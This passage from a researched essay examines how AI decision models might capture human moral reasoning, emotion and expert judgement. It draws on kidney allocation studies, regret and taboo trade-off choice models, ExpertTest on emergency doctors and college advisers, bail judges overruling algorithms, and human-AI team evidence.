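Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to build this kind of reasoning into a model. Their model has two stages. An editing rule first transforms each feature, and a comparison rule then combines the results. With the Bradley-Terry model as the comparison rule, the probability of choosing patient A over patient B can be written as

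P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ[hᵢ(aᵢ) − hᵢ(bᵢ)]))

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two patients' values on feature i, and hᵢ is the editing rule for that feature. If every rule simply multiplies a feature by a weight, this is the ordinary logit model. For someone who cares only whether a patient has children, h would be 0 for no children and the same positive number for one, two or five. The rule for one feature can also depend on another, so children could count only for younger patients. The comparison rule can be simpler too, such as counting how many features favour each patient.

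The software learns each person's editing rules from her choices, so nobody has to know them in advance. Cousins and colleagues report that on kidney allocation decisions, their models were at least as accurate as earlier models of pairwise choice. If they are merely about as accurate, someone who only wants predictions has little reason to switch. The stronger argument for these models is that a person can read her own rules and object to them. One of the 20 interviewees worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process".

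A model that matches someone's choices may still misdescribe their reasoning, because different rules can produce the same choices. This model also assumes that the order of the two patients doesn't affect the answer, though it could. Because it considers one pair at a time, it can't represent the preference of the woman who wants each group served once.

### What the designer decides

Every method described so far depends on a list of features that somebody chose. In the interviews, the patient profiles gave the level of obesity but not its cause. Some participants held obesity against a patient only if the patient was responsible for it, and one urged caution if it had a genetic cause. A single weight for obesity would combine judgements that depend on what each participant imagined the cause to be.

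Missing facts may also explain why some answers changed. Four participants wanted more information before they could be sure. If a person assumes on Monday that a patient's dependants are toddlers and on Thursday that they are teenagers, she may choose differently without having changed her values. Adding features would reduce the guesswork but make each question harder, and people were less consistent on hard questions.

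Designers also decide which imaginary patients to show. For most of their comparisons, Keswani and colleagues drew each feature at random and independently of the others. This helps to separate the weight of each feature, but it produces combinations that doctors may rarely see. The answers also don't affect who gets a kidney. In the study of premature babies by Verhoeven and colleagues, parents' wishes seemed to count for more with real families than in the experiment. Still, imaginary cases can affect people strongly. One interviewee said of a choice between two invented patients, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Imaginary cases also let researchers ask about rare or terrible choices without harming anyone.

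The choice of respondents can matter as much as the questions. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* cites one study in which kidney specialists focused on patients' health and preferred to leave social considerations to policy-makers, and another in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public favoured different allocation policies. Some of the paper's own 20 interviewees suspected that being parents made them favour patients with dependants, and hoped that an AI would be more objective. A model trained on their choices would learn the same tendency. Asking a wider range of people would weaken it, if enough of them had no children.

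## Do emotional judgements carry information that a decision should use?

The interviewees who suspected that being parents had biased them toward patients with dependants treated their feelings as a source of error. But those feelings may also have helped them notice something real, since parents know what it would mean for small children to lose their mother. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether emotion distorts judgement or informs it. The disagreement matters to anyone building a decision system from people's judgements, because they have to choose whether to keep the emotion in those judgements or filter it out.

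### Emotions as evidence about values

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) that emotions are judgements about what matters in a person's life. On her account, a nurse who feels compassion for Ruth thinks that Ruth is suffering badly, that she doesn't deserve it, and that her welfare is important. Compassion, unlike a headache, is therefore based on thoughts that can each be right or wrong. If the nurse learns that Ruth has recovered and gone home, the compassion loses its basis.

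In *Moral Emotions and Risky Technologies* (2019), Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft, applies a similar idea to dangerous technologies. She explains that conventional risk management multiplies the probability of a harm by its size. Suppose a company could build a chemical plant at either of two sites, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an accident that would kill 100 people. Both sites score 0.1 expected deaths a year. At one, the people in danger work at the plant and voted for it. At the other, they are villagers who will earn nothing from it and were not consulted. The villagers' indignation points to a difference that the score leaves out.

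Indignation may help people notice that a calculation leaves out consent and fairness. An analyst could then add both, after which the indignation may no longer be needed. Roeser warns both against basing policy only on quantitative methods and against exploiting irrational emotions to win support for a risky technology.

The best-known experimental evidence that emotions help people decide comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. He studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They were still intelligent but showed little emotion and made ruinous choices in their own lives. In 1997, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues had six of these patients and ten healthy people play a card game with four packs. Two packs paid $100 a card and two paid $50, but the $100 packs also carried heavier fines. Ten cards from a $100 pack lost $250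 overall, while ten from a $50 pack gained $250. Healthy players began to sweat slightly when about to choose from a $100 pack, and started avoiding those packs, before they could explain what was wrong with them. The patients showed no such response and kept choosing badly, including some who had worked out which packs were bad.

Other researchers also found that patients with this damage play the game badly, but they dispute the reason. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked healthy players more detailed questions and found that they usually knew which packs were better by the time they chose well. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah changed the order of the cards so that the bad packs no longer opened with a run of wins. The patients then did as well as healthy people, so they may have struggled in the original game to abandon a choice that had won at first.

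Even on Damasio's interpretation, the players' feelings carried information about a fact, which was that certain packs lost money. The experimenters could check those feelings against the fines. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether compassion for Ruth tracks a value, so no experiment of this kind can settle Nussbaum's claim.

### Feelings that ignore numbers

Paul Slovic and his colleagues use the term "affect heuristic" for when people judge the risks and benefits of something by whether it gives them a good or bad feeling overall. In an experiment published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues gave people information that made a technology seem more beneficial. The participants then judged the technology less risky, although the information had not mentioned risk.

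This could be a serious problem when many lives are at stake, because feelings may hardly respond to quantity. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* describes emotion as an on/off system that images and stories can trigger but numbers barely affect. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* gives the example of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who drowned on the way to Greece. After newspapers published photographs of him in September 2015, daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold. The drowning of 700 refugees the following May received much less news coverage.

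The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that sharing another person's feelings draws attention to that person and away from everyone else. He cites an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues in which participants heard about Sheri, a fictional ten-year-old with a fatal illness, and could move her up a waiting list ahead of other children who needed treatment. Most of those asked to imagine her feelings moved her up, compared with a minority of those asked to stay objective. Bloom thinks people should care about others without trying to feel what they feel.

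Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are emotions, which are quick and work well in familiar situations, but unfamiliar problems need the manual mode, which is slow reasoning. Deciding who gets an organ from a waiting list of thousands of strangers is a good candidate for manual mode.

For this side, researchers most often cite an experiment in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). It paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each for completing an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. One version showed a photograph of a hungry girl and described her, and the other gave statistics about hunger in Africa. Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people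 react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Without the lesson, people gave an average of $2.83 for the girl and $1.17 in response to the statistics. With it, they gave $1.36 and $1.26, so the lesson almost closed the gap, mostly by reducing donations for the girl.

Emotion is less clearly the cause than these figures suggest. Participants also rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. But the ratings correlated more strongly with donations among people who saw the girl and had not read the lesson (0.55) than in the other groups (0.33 to 0.39).

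The result has also not held up well. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and classes it as failed. In that attempt, whether the victim was identifiable explained essentially none of the variation in giving, and the confidence interval's upper limit was 0.3%. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 earlier results and found an average correlation of only 0.05.

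If a name and a photograph make little difference, one objection to emotional judgements becomes much weaker. But people may still neglect numbers. According to the research blog Data Colada, Hsee and colleagues found that people asked to help 20 needy children offered about as much as other people asked to help one. When the same people considered one child and then 20, they gave more for the 20. Seeing both cases seems to have led them to take the number into account without anyone telling them to ignore their feelings.

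### Regret in a formula

Designers can also build an emotion into the model itself. In 2008, Caspar Chorus and colleagues proposed random regret minimisation to explain how people choose between ways of travelling. The model assumes that people try to avoid wishing they had chosen differently, so an option is penalised for each attribute on which another option beats it. In the version that Chorus published later, the regret of option i is

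R(i) = Σ Σ ln(1 + exp[βₘ(xⱼₘ − xᵢₘ)])

where the sums run over every other option j and every attribute m, xᵢₘ is option i's value on the attribute, and βₘ is the weight of the attribute. The option with the least regret is the most likely choice. "Random" refers to unexplained variation, which the model handles as the logit model does.

Suppose a patient can have one of three treatments. The table gives their scores for survival and comfort, already multiplied by their weights.

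| Treatment | Survival | Comfort | Ordinary utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 7 | 7.18 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6.27 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 6 | 9.11 |

Ordinary utility adds the two scores, and A has the highest total. B has the lowest regret under the regret model, because it is never far behind on either score and the formula adds much more regret for a loss than it removes for a win. C beats A on comfort by 5 points, which adds 5.01 to A's regret. A beats C on survival by 6 points, but a win can only lower the regret for that comparison from 0.69, the value for a tie, toward zero.

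If C becomes unavailable, A's regret falls to 2.18 and B's to 3.18, so the regret model now ranks A first as well. The regret and utility models always agree when there are only two options, because ln(1 + exp(d)) − ln(1 + exp(−d)) = d, which makes the difference in regret equal to the difference in utility. The pairwise comparisons in the kidney studies therefore can't be used to detect regret of this kind, however many people answer. Ten Broeke and colleagues note that BAIT could use a regret model instead of the ordinary one they fitted for premature babies.

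A critic could object that the choice between A and B shouldn't depend on whether C, which the patient doesn't want, is on the list. A defender could answer that regret is a real consequence, because the patient will live with knowing what she gave up. The formula can't settle this disagreement. It can't even show that anyone felt regret, since people who just want a choice they can easily justify would also tend to pick B.

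### Exchanging lives for money

Some people object to making a trade at all. *Taboo trade-off aversion* (Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who would pay €20 to avoid an hour's travel to see a friend. If the friend offered to make the journey herself for €20, most people in that position would be offended. Psychologists call a trade taboo when it sacrifices something people hold sacred, such as a life or a friendship, for something ordinary, such as money. The reverse trade is not taboo, since nobody minds spending money to save a life.

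Chorus and colleagues add this aversion to the usual weighted sum:

V = Σ βₘxₘ + τ·I

The indicator I is 1 if an option makes something sacred worse and something ordinary better, and 0 otherwise. The penalty τ should be negative if people dislike such trades.

The model was tested on 99 Dutch car commuters, who each said whether they supported 16 versions of a national transport plan. Each version raised or lowered car tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year. Nine of the 16 versions contained at least one taboo trade.

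The estimated penalty was −0.44. For a plan that cut tax and injuries but lengthened journeys and caused five more deaths a year, the model predicts 43% support, and 42% of the commuters supported it. Without the penalty, the same weights would predict 54%. On the nine plans with a taboo trade, the model's average error was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for an ordinary logit model.

The evidence for the penalty was borderline, passing the usual 5% threshold only in a test that assumed the effect would be negative. The evidence was stronger when the researchers let the penalty vary from person to person. But commuters did not rate plans with taboo trades as harder to judge than other plans with as many trade-offs, which is surprising if those trades distressed them. The researchers also did not ask the commuters which of the four effects they held sacred.

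Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, repeated the test with Dutch health policies. In one experiment, 708 people chose between insurance policies that changed the monthly premium and the number of patients who died for lack of cover, and the penalty was large and clear. In another, 691 people considered raising premiums to restore lower-quality donor organs for transplant. This experiment found no detectable penalty on average. A penalty appeared in only one of four groups of respondents, about 16% of the sample, and the evidence there was weak. When Smeele and colleagues split respondents into groups, they set the penalty to zero wherever it came out clearly positive, reasoning that a liking for taboo trades contradicted the theory. This may have removed noise, but also results that could have counted against the theory.

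The choice of model has large consequences for policy. In the insurance experiment, the ordinary model implied that people would pay €1.98 a month to save 1,000 lives, and the taboo model implied €0.57. But the taboo model also implied that they would pay €20.26 a month to avoid a policy that lowered premiums at the cost of lives. On these figures, a premium cut that led to 10,000 extra deaths would do harm worth €25.96 a month to each person, and €20.26 of that harm would remain even if the cut led to only one death.

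A follower of Slovic might see this as the on/off response again and leave out the €20.26. Someone who thinks governments should never trade lives for lower premiums would say it expresses a principle that applies regardless of the number of victims. Choices alone can't show which description fits the respondents.

Slides from a research project at Delft University of Technology (2019) propose using moral choice models to develop a "human-inspired moral compass for AI". Chorus and colleagues are more cautious. They offer their model as a description of behaviour and say that much work remains before anyone knows how policy-makers should use it. One of their doubts is that citizens may feel the discomfort only when they make the trade themselves, so there may be none to count if a government imposes it without consulting them.

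### What records hold of emotion

A transplant register does not record indignation, but other records contain signs of emotion. A clinic may keep a patient's letters and recordings of his calls, and a social media company has data showing which posts a user answered within seconds. Engineers can train models to classify the emotions in such material.

Language models have become good at one part of this. In 2025, Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave six of them five standard tests of emotional intelligence, which ask questions such as what a person in a short story probably feels or how best to calm that person. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in earlier studies that tried out the tests. Those were mostly 2024 models, so current ones may do better. But the tests have an answer key, and the stories include the facts that explain the feeling, while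 someone who calls a hospital in a flat voice gives much less information.

Real people's emotions are hard to label accurately. Most datasets of emotional text record what paid readers thought the writer felt, which is a proxy for what the writer did feel. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the two by asking writers to label their own posts. Neither human readers nor language models labelled the writers' feelings accurately, although the models did better than the humans in nearly every comparison. Facial expressions are also an imperfect proxy. A 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl less than half the time when they are angry, and also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating.

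Even a perfect emotion detector would leave out most of what Nussbaum and Roeser value in an emotion. Suppose a hospital's software correctly labels Daniel as angry during a call about his place on the kidney waiting list. The label doesn't show why he is angry. He may have heard that a kidney went out of sequence to someone below him, in which case his anger is a complaint about the fairness of the system. He may be angry that nobody will cover his lost wages, which reveals a constraint on his choices. Or he may have argued with his brother that morning, and his anger is unrelated to the waiting list.

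If Daniel explains his anger during the call, a language model could probably extract the reason from the transcript, but the hospital would have that reason only because the call gave him a chance to explain. If he didn't explain, the model could guess the most common reason for such anger. It would be most likely to miss complaints that are rare or that nobody has made before.

### Which feelings to act on

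Psyche's *Emotions should be in the heart of complex political debates* argues that compassion can reveal what a cost-benefit analysis misses. It adds that emotions, like any other source of insight, can mislead, and that people should test them against science and further reflection.

The easiest test is whether a feeling depends on a false belief. If the villagers near the chemical plant learn that an accident is far less likely than they thought, their fear should fade. But they may still be indignant that nobody asked them, because the lower probability doesn't change that.

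Another test is whether the feeling persists when the wording changes. Chorus and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock about a government that saves $100 million by cleaning up less of a hazardous waste site, which leads to 200 deaths. Between 35% and 72% of people supported the decision, depending on how the researchers presented it. Support rose sharply when they added that the government had concluded the decision was morally right. That statement adds no facts about the waste site, so outrage that it can dispel, or support that depends on it, is a weak basis for policy.

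Reflection can also weaken a feeling without improving the judgement. The people who read the lesson about statistics became more consistent by giving less to the hungry girl, but they gave no more to the other children. Small and colleagues point out that there is no correct amount to give, so consistency alone can't show whether people should give less to one child or more to the rest.

It helps to separate what a feeling is about from what triggered it. Suppose a nurse wants Ruth to have the kidney after seeing a photograph of Ruth's children. A colleague could ask whether the nurse would feel the same about a patient whose children she had never seen. If so, she has identified a consideration that a committee could weigh for every patient. If not, the photograph probably caused the feeling, and basing the decision on it would be unfair to Daniel.

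## Do people in the loop know things the records do not, and do they use them well?

The nurse who saw the photograph of Ruth's children knew something that the transplant register doesn't record, but it may have made her judgement worse. The same doubt applies to anyone who decides about a person they have met. A doctor, a college adviser or a judge usually has private information, meaning facts about the case that aren't among a model's features. Psychologists and economists have tested for seventy years whether experts predict better than formulas, and more recently whether private information helps the experts.

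### Clinical and statistical prediction

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining evidence about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the evidence and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a clerk or a computer puts the evidence into a formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both on the same task. In every study, the formula did at least as well as the experts, even though many of the formulas were far from the best available.

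In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a much larger meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and human behaviour, in which formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than experts. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. More experienced experts fared no better against the formulas. Experts also did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included an interview, which counts against the idea that talking to people will correct the record.

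Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, argued that people are good at choosing what information to consider but bad at combining it. In a 1979 paper he described an admissions committee at the University of Oregon whose ratings of applicants had a correlation of only 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the same students. An equally weighted sum of test scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of the applicant's college had a correlation of 0.48. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee, because only the students it admitted had later ratings. But other studies found that a formula fitted to an expert's own past judgements often predicts better than the expert, because it applies the same weights every time. This is an argument for methods like BAIT, which replace a group of doctors with a model of their choices.

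The formulas still needed people to pick the variables, and in some early studies the inputs were themselves clinicians' impressions of a patient.

Meehl also allowed an exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to show up in data on cinema visits. Lola's neighbour, who got her ready for school each morning, may have been a similar exception, though a much less certain one. Unlike the professor's injury, most of what people learn in conversation is neither easy to verify nor close to decisive. In 1989, Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, so their bad corrections outnumber their good ones.

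### Knowing more and predicting worse

Experts can have useful information that the records lack and still predict less accurately than a model, because they combine the information badly. Suppose patients with a severe illness stay in hospital three days longer than average, and patients with a mild one three days less. Having help at home, which nobody records, shortens a stay by one day, and having none lengthens it by one. A model that uses only the severity of the illness is always wrong by one day. A doctor who knows both facts, but assumes each changes the stay by one day, is always wrong by two.

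A hospital that kept only the more accurate of the two would choose the model. But anyone who knew both the severity of the illness and the doctor's guess could work out whether each patient had help at home, and then predict every stay exactly.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give a more general version of this example and propose a way to detect such knowledge. Their test doesn't compare the expert's accuracy with a model's. It asks whether, among people with the same recorded features X, the expert's decision Ŷ still carries information about the outcome Y. If the expert adds nothing, then

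Y ⫫ Ŷ | X

which means that Y and Ŷ are independent once X is known. The test, called ExpertTest, looks for evidence against this in four steps.

1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Make a copy of the data in which a coin toss decides, for each pair, whether to swap the expert's two decisions.
3. Repeat this many times, for example to get 1,000 shuffled copies.
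4. Count how often a shuffled copy fits the outcomes better than the real decisions do, breaking ties at random.

If the expert used only the recorded features, it shouldn't matter which member of a pair received which decision, so the real data should look like any shuffled copy. If almost none of the copies fit as well as the real decisions, the expert probably knew something that separated people whose records look the same. The share of copies that fit better is essentially the p-value.

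A simplified version of the test uses ten pairs of patients with identical records. In each pair, the doctor admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need a hospital. A doctor with no private information would have an even chance of admitting the right patient in each pair, as with a coin toss. The probability of being right in nine or more pairs would be (10 + 1)/2¹⁰, or 11/1,024, which is about 1%.

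Pairs in which the doctor treated both patients alike, or in which both patients fared alike, contribute nothing, because swapping the decisions leaves the number of mistakes unchanged. A swap never changes how many patients the doctor admits, so one that makes things worse always adds exactly one needless admission and one dangerous discharge. The analyst can therefore get the result without deciding how much worse a dangerous discharge is than a wasted bed.

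### Doctors and bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. Patients who score 0 or 1 can usually go home safely.

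The researchers counted a patient as needing a hospital if she required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42% of the patients met this definition. The table compares the doctors' decisions with two simple rules.

| Who would be admitted | Share of all patients admitted | Share admitted among those who needed it | Share sent home among those who didn't | Correct decisions |
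|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

The doctors rank last on the usual measure of accuracy. But the most accurate rule would send home more than a quarter of the patients who needed a hospital, so few doctors would want to adopt it. The rule that admits everyone who scores above 1 is a stronger alternative, since it would admit almost as many of these patients as the doctors did and fewer people overall.

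Yet the doctors clearly distinguished between patients with the same nine facts. Of 1,000 pairs of such patients, 44 could affect the result, and the doctors were right in 42. The chance of getting 42 or more heads in 44 coin tosses is less than one in ten billion, so none of the 1,000 shuffled copies would be expected to match that. When the researchers used all 1,808 possible pairs, 265 of which did not match exactly, the doctors were right in 66 and wrong in four.

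The test gives strong evidence that the doctors' decisions reflected information the score lacked, but it doesn't measure how useful that information was. The doctors admitted nearly everyone, so most pairs could not show any difference. The finding also applies only to a model with those nine features. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the score. A better model could use that information without a doctor when a patient's medical records list their drugs, but a doctor may have to ask patients who have had little contact with the health system.

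The test can't rule out another explanation, because it assumes that the decision to admit a patient doesn't affect the outcome. A patient in a hospital bed is more likely to receive urgent treatment than one at home, so she would count as having needed admission partly because she was admitted. Alur and colleagues point out that a separate specialist usually decided on treatment, and that they could see whether discharged patients came back. Both facts make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

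Clinicians' predictions don't always make a model more accurate. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* compared predictions of which patients in treatment for self-injury would stop injuring themselves. A machine learning model was right 67% of the time and the clinicians 63%, a difference that could easily be chance. When the model was also given the clinicians' predictions, it was right 65% of the time. The clinicians were no more accurate when they were more confident, and there was no sign that they improved as they treated more patients. The study had only about 130 patients, though, so it could have missed a modest contribution from the clinicians.

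### College advisers

An emergency doctor's decision can be treated as a prediction, but a college adviser tries to change what happens to a student. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted ExpertTest to advising, using data from Georgia State University. The university had taken part in a trial that randomly assigned 1,037 new students to ordinary advising or a more intensive programme. In the programme, specially trained advisers regularly reviewed students' degree plans and had access to a computer's estimate of each student's academic risk. After four years, students in the programme had earned six more credits on average and had grades 0.16 points higher. After six years, their graduation rate was 7 percentage points higher.

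These results show that the programme as a whole helped, but not whether anything the advisers learned in conversation contributed. The programme's five advisers held 5,269 meetings. For each one, they recorded which of 20 kinds of intervention they had made, such as correcting a student's timetable or suggesting career counselling, and for some they added written comments.

Schechtman and colleagues paired similar students, using facts from enrollment such as school grades and family finances but not race. They swapped the advisers' interventions within each pair and checked whether the real ones fitted the students' results better than the swapped ones. After they removed students with missing data, 424 remained. Four kinds of intervention were related to whether a student's grades reached 3.5 that term, and a fifth to whether the student came back the next term. These five kinds made up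 about two-thirds of all interventions (5,615 of 8,385). The researchers describe them as plausibly "expertly targeted" with context that an algorithm lacked.

The advisers' notes give examples of that context. One student had a health condition that made walking difficult, so the adviser looked for classes close together. Another was at college mainly because of pressure from a father who had never been able to go, but the student had promised to give the first year a proper try, so the adviser looked for classes that would inspire the student to stay. A third felt lost in a mathematics course and wanted to retake it in the summer. The adviser agreed because the student had already coped with two summer classes. A fourth wanted to put off mathematics just to have a break from it, and the adviser argued against this because the delay would have put the degree behind schedule.

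A model could include a checkbox for "wants to postpone mathematics", but the last two students would both have ticked it, whereas the advisers responded to their reasons for wanting to postpone.

Three of the five interventions were associated with worse results. For example, students whose advisers told them to book an appointment were less likely to get high grades. Bad advice could explain this, but it is more likely that the advisers were focusing on students who were already in trouble. The notes support this explanation, since they show that some of the students had nowhere permanent to live or had lost their place in a course because they couldn't pay.

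In most comments that gave a reason for requesting an appointment, however, the reason was only that the student had missed one or never booked one, which a computer could easily record. The test also used only what the university knew when the student enrolled, so an adviser who responded to a failed first-term course could pass the test even though the grade was in the university's files. The researchers had no access to the risk estimates that the advisers had seen, so the study can't show how often the advisers had information that the system lacked.

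Passing the test is also necessary but not sufficient for expertise as Schechtman and colleagues define it. An adviser's action must help the student, the adviser must choose it because of a fact missing from the algorithm's data, and that fact must make the action work better for this student. They prove that data on features, actions and outcomes can't establish all of this, because different causes can produce the same pattern. For example, a student who asks for help with next term's timetable probably already intends to return, so timetable advice would be correlated with returning even if it were useless. Timetable advice is one of the five kinds of intervention that passed, and advisers routinely gave it to most students.

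The figure of two in three therefore counts every intervention of a kind that passed, although nobody checked them individually. The statistical evidence was also weak. After a correction for testing many interventions at once, all five p-values were between 0.04 and 0.05, just under the usual threshold.

The trial covered eleven institutions, and the programme had significant benefits only at Georgia State. Some of the others never managed to give students a main adviser from a central office, and many couldn't keep enough advisers. At Georgia State each adviser in the programme had about 150 students, half the university's normal number. An adviser with 700 students, as was once usual there, would have little chance to hear about a father's expectations.

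### Judges who overrule an algorithm

If people have information a model lacks, letting them overrule it should improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this with bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime if released, and recommends release or detention. Judges often overrule it, both to release defendants it recommends detaining and to detain defendants it recommends releasing.

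A judge may depart from the algorithm's recommendation because she is more lenient, which is a matter of values, or because she disagrees about which defendants are dangerous, which is a question of fact. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 75% of defendants, they compared her decisions with releasing the 75% who had the lowest risk scores. Because both release the same share, any difference in misconduct comes from which defendants the judge chose.

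Outcomes are missing for defendants with low scores whom a judge jailed anyway, a problem called selective labels. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers relied on the near-random assignment of cases, which gives each judge a similar mix of defendants. In an invented example, one judge releases 80% of the defendants with low scores, and 10% of those released miss court or commit a crime. A more lenient judge releases 90% of the same kind of defendants, and 11% of those released do so. Extending this trend to a judge who releases all of them gives an estimate of 12% for the algorithm. A judge who released the same number of people as the algorithm but chose them differently, and saw 14% misbehave, would have done two points worse.

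The estimate depends on the line staying straight beyond the most lenient judge. It might not, because the defendants whom even that judge jails could be the ones with the most alarming signs. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they drew the line in other ways, and when they stopped at the most lenient judge and calculated upper and lower limits for the rest.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overruled the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and the other 10% beat it in both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random which cases to override. Angelova and colleagues later published the work in the *Review of Economic Studies*, and the abstract of that version gives the same 90/10 split.

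The better judges differed from the others mainly in how they used information that was not in the records. They had similar backgrounds, politics and experience, although far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They also overruled the algorithm about as often, and for defendants whose records looked similar.

To show this, the researchers fitted a model to each group's decisions, using only information available to the original algorithm. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as Dawes had described, because what they added to the record was mostly noise. The better judges outperformed their model, so their private information must have been useful.

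The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also overreacted after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. They became much more likely to jail defendants with low risk scores, and their decisions got no more accurate. This resembles Bloom and Slovic's worry that one striking person can change how everyone else is treated.

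In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race when deciding whether to require bail money. The better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could pay. They were also more likely to order treatment or counselling as a condition of release. These orders may help explain their success, and that would have little to do with prediction, since a defendant who gets treatment for an addiction may be less likely to miss court.

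These results are compatible with the bleeding study. ExpertTest can detect useful information in decisions that are, on the whole, worse than a formula's. Angelova and colleagues measured the net effect of everything a judge added, good and bad. A judge may notice a defendant's untreated illness and still do worse than the algorithm because she also reacts to last week's news.

The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which simplifies the comparison. If a judge broke that rule to keep a mother with her children, the comparison would count the decision as a mistake, which is another example of the omitted-payoff problem. The results held when the researchers weighted different kinds of misconduct by their harm to society and when they looked separately at defendants of different races and ages, but they could not check for every aim a judge might have.

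Evidence from other fields is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which hiring managers who often overruled a test hired worse employees, and another in which most of doctors' departures from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. They also cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, which might reflect expertise or only confidence.

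### Teams of people and AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses appeared mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing a text, went better.

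People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. This is probably because someone who is less accurate than a system is also poor at spotting its errors.

These experiments all date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they are weak evidence about current systems, which are better than people at many more tasks. If the pattern holds, people would find it harder to add anything to these newer systems. But the experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most had overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them how each case turned out. Teams seemed to do better in studies that gave this feedback.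 Explanations of the AI's advice helped when participants also received the feedback and hurt when they didn't. These results are tentative because the studies differed in many other ways, but they are consistent with the case of the bail judges, who never learn what the people they jailed would have done.

Field studies since then have been more encouraging. In 2025, Veronica Hernström, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women, in which an AI system sorted scans by risk and marked suspicious areas for radiologists. Radiologists using the system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard screening, and had 44% fewer scans to read. False alarms were about equally common in both groups. The same year, Robert Korom and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, described almost 40,000 visits to primary care clinics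 in Nairobi. Clinicians who had a language model checking their notes made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment, according to doctors who reviewed the records.

Both studies compared people who had AI with people who didn't. Neither included patients whom the AI handled alone, so the studies show that AI can help radiologists and clinicians, but not how much the radiologists and clinicians contributed. A hospital would need such a group to learn whether the information its staff have and the records lack makes a difference, but there are good ethical reasons not to leave patients to the AI alone.

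What people contribute may depend on the information they receive. In a 2023 experiment that Angelova and colleagues cite, AI predictions made radiologists more likely to decide correctly on average only when the radiologists also received background information about the patient.

### Rules that require human oversight

Many governments assume that a person who can overrule an algorithm will catch its mistakes. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, reviewed 41 policies based on this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some forbid fully automated decisions. Others require that officials keep the power to overrule the algorithm, or that their involvement be "meaningful".

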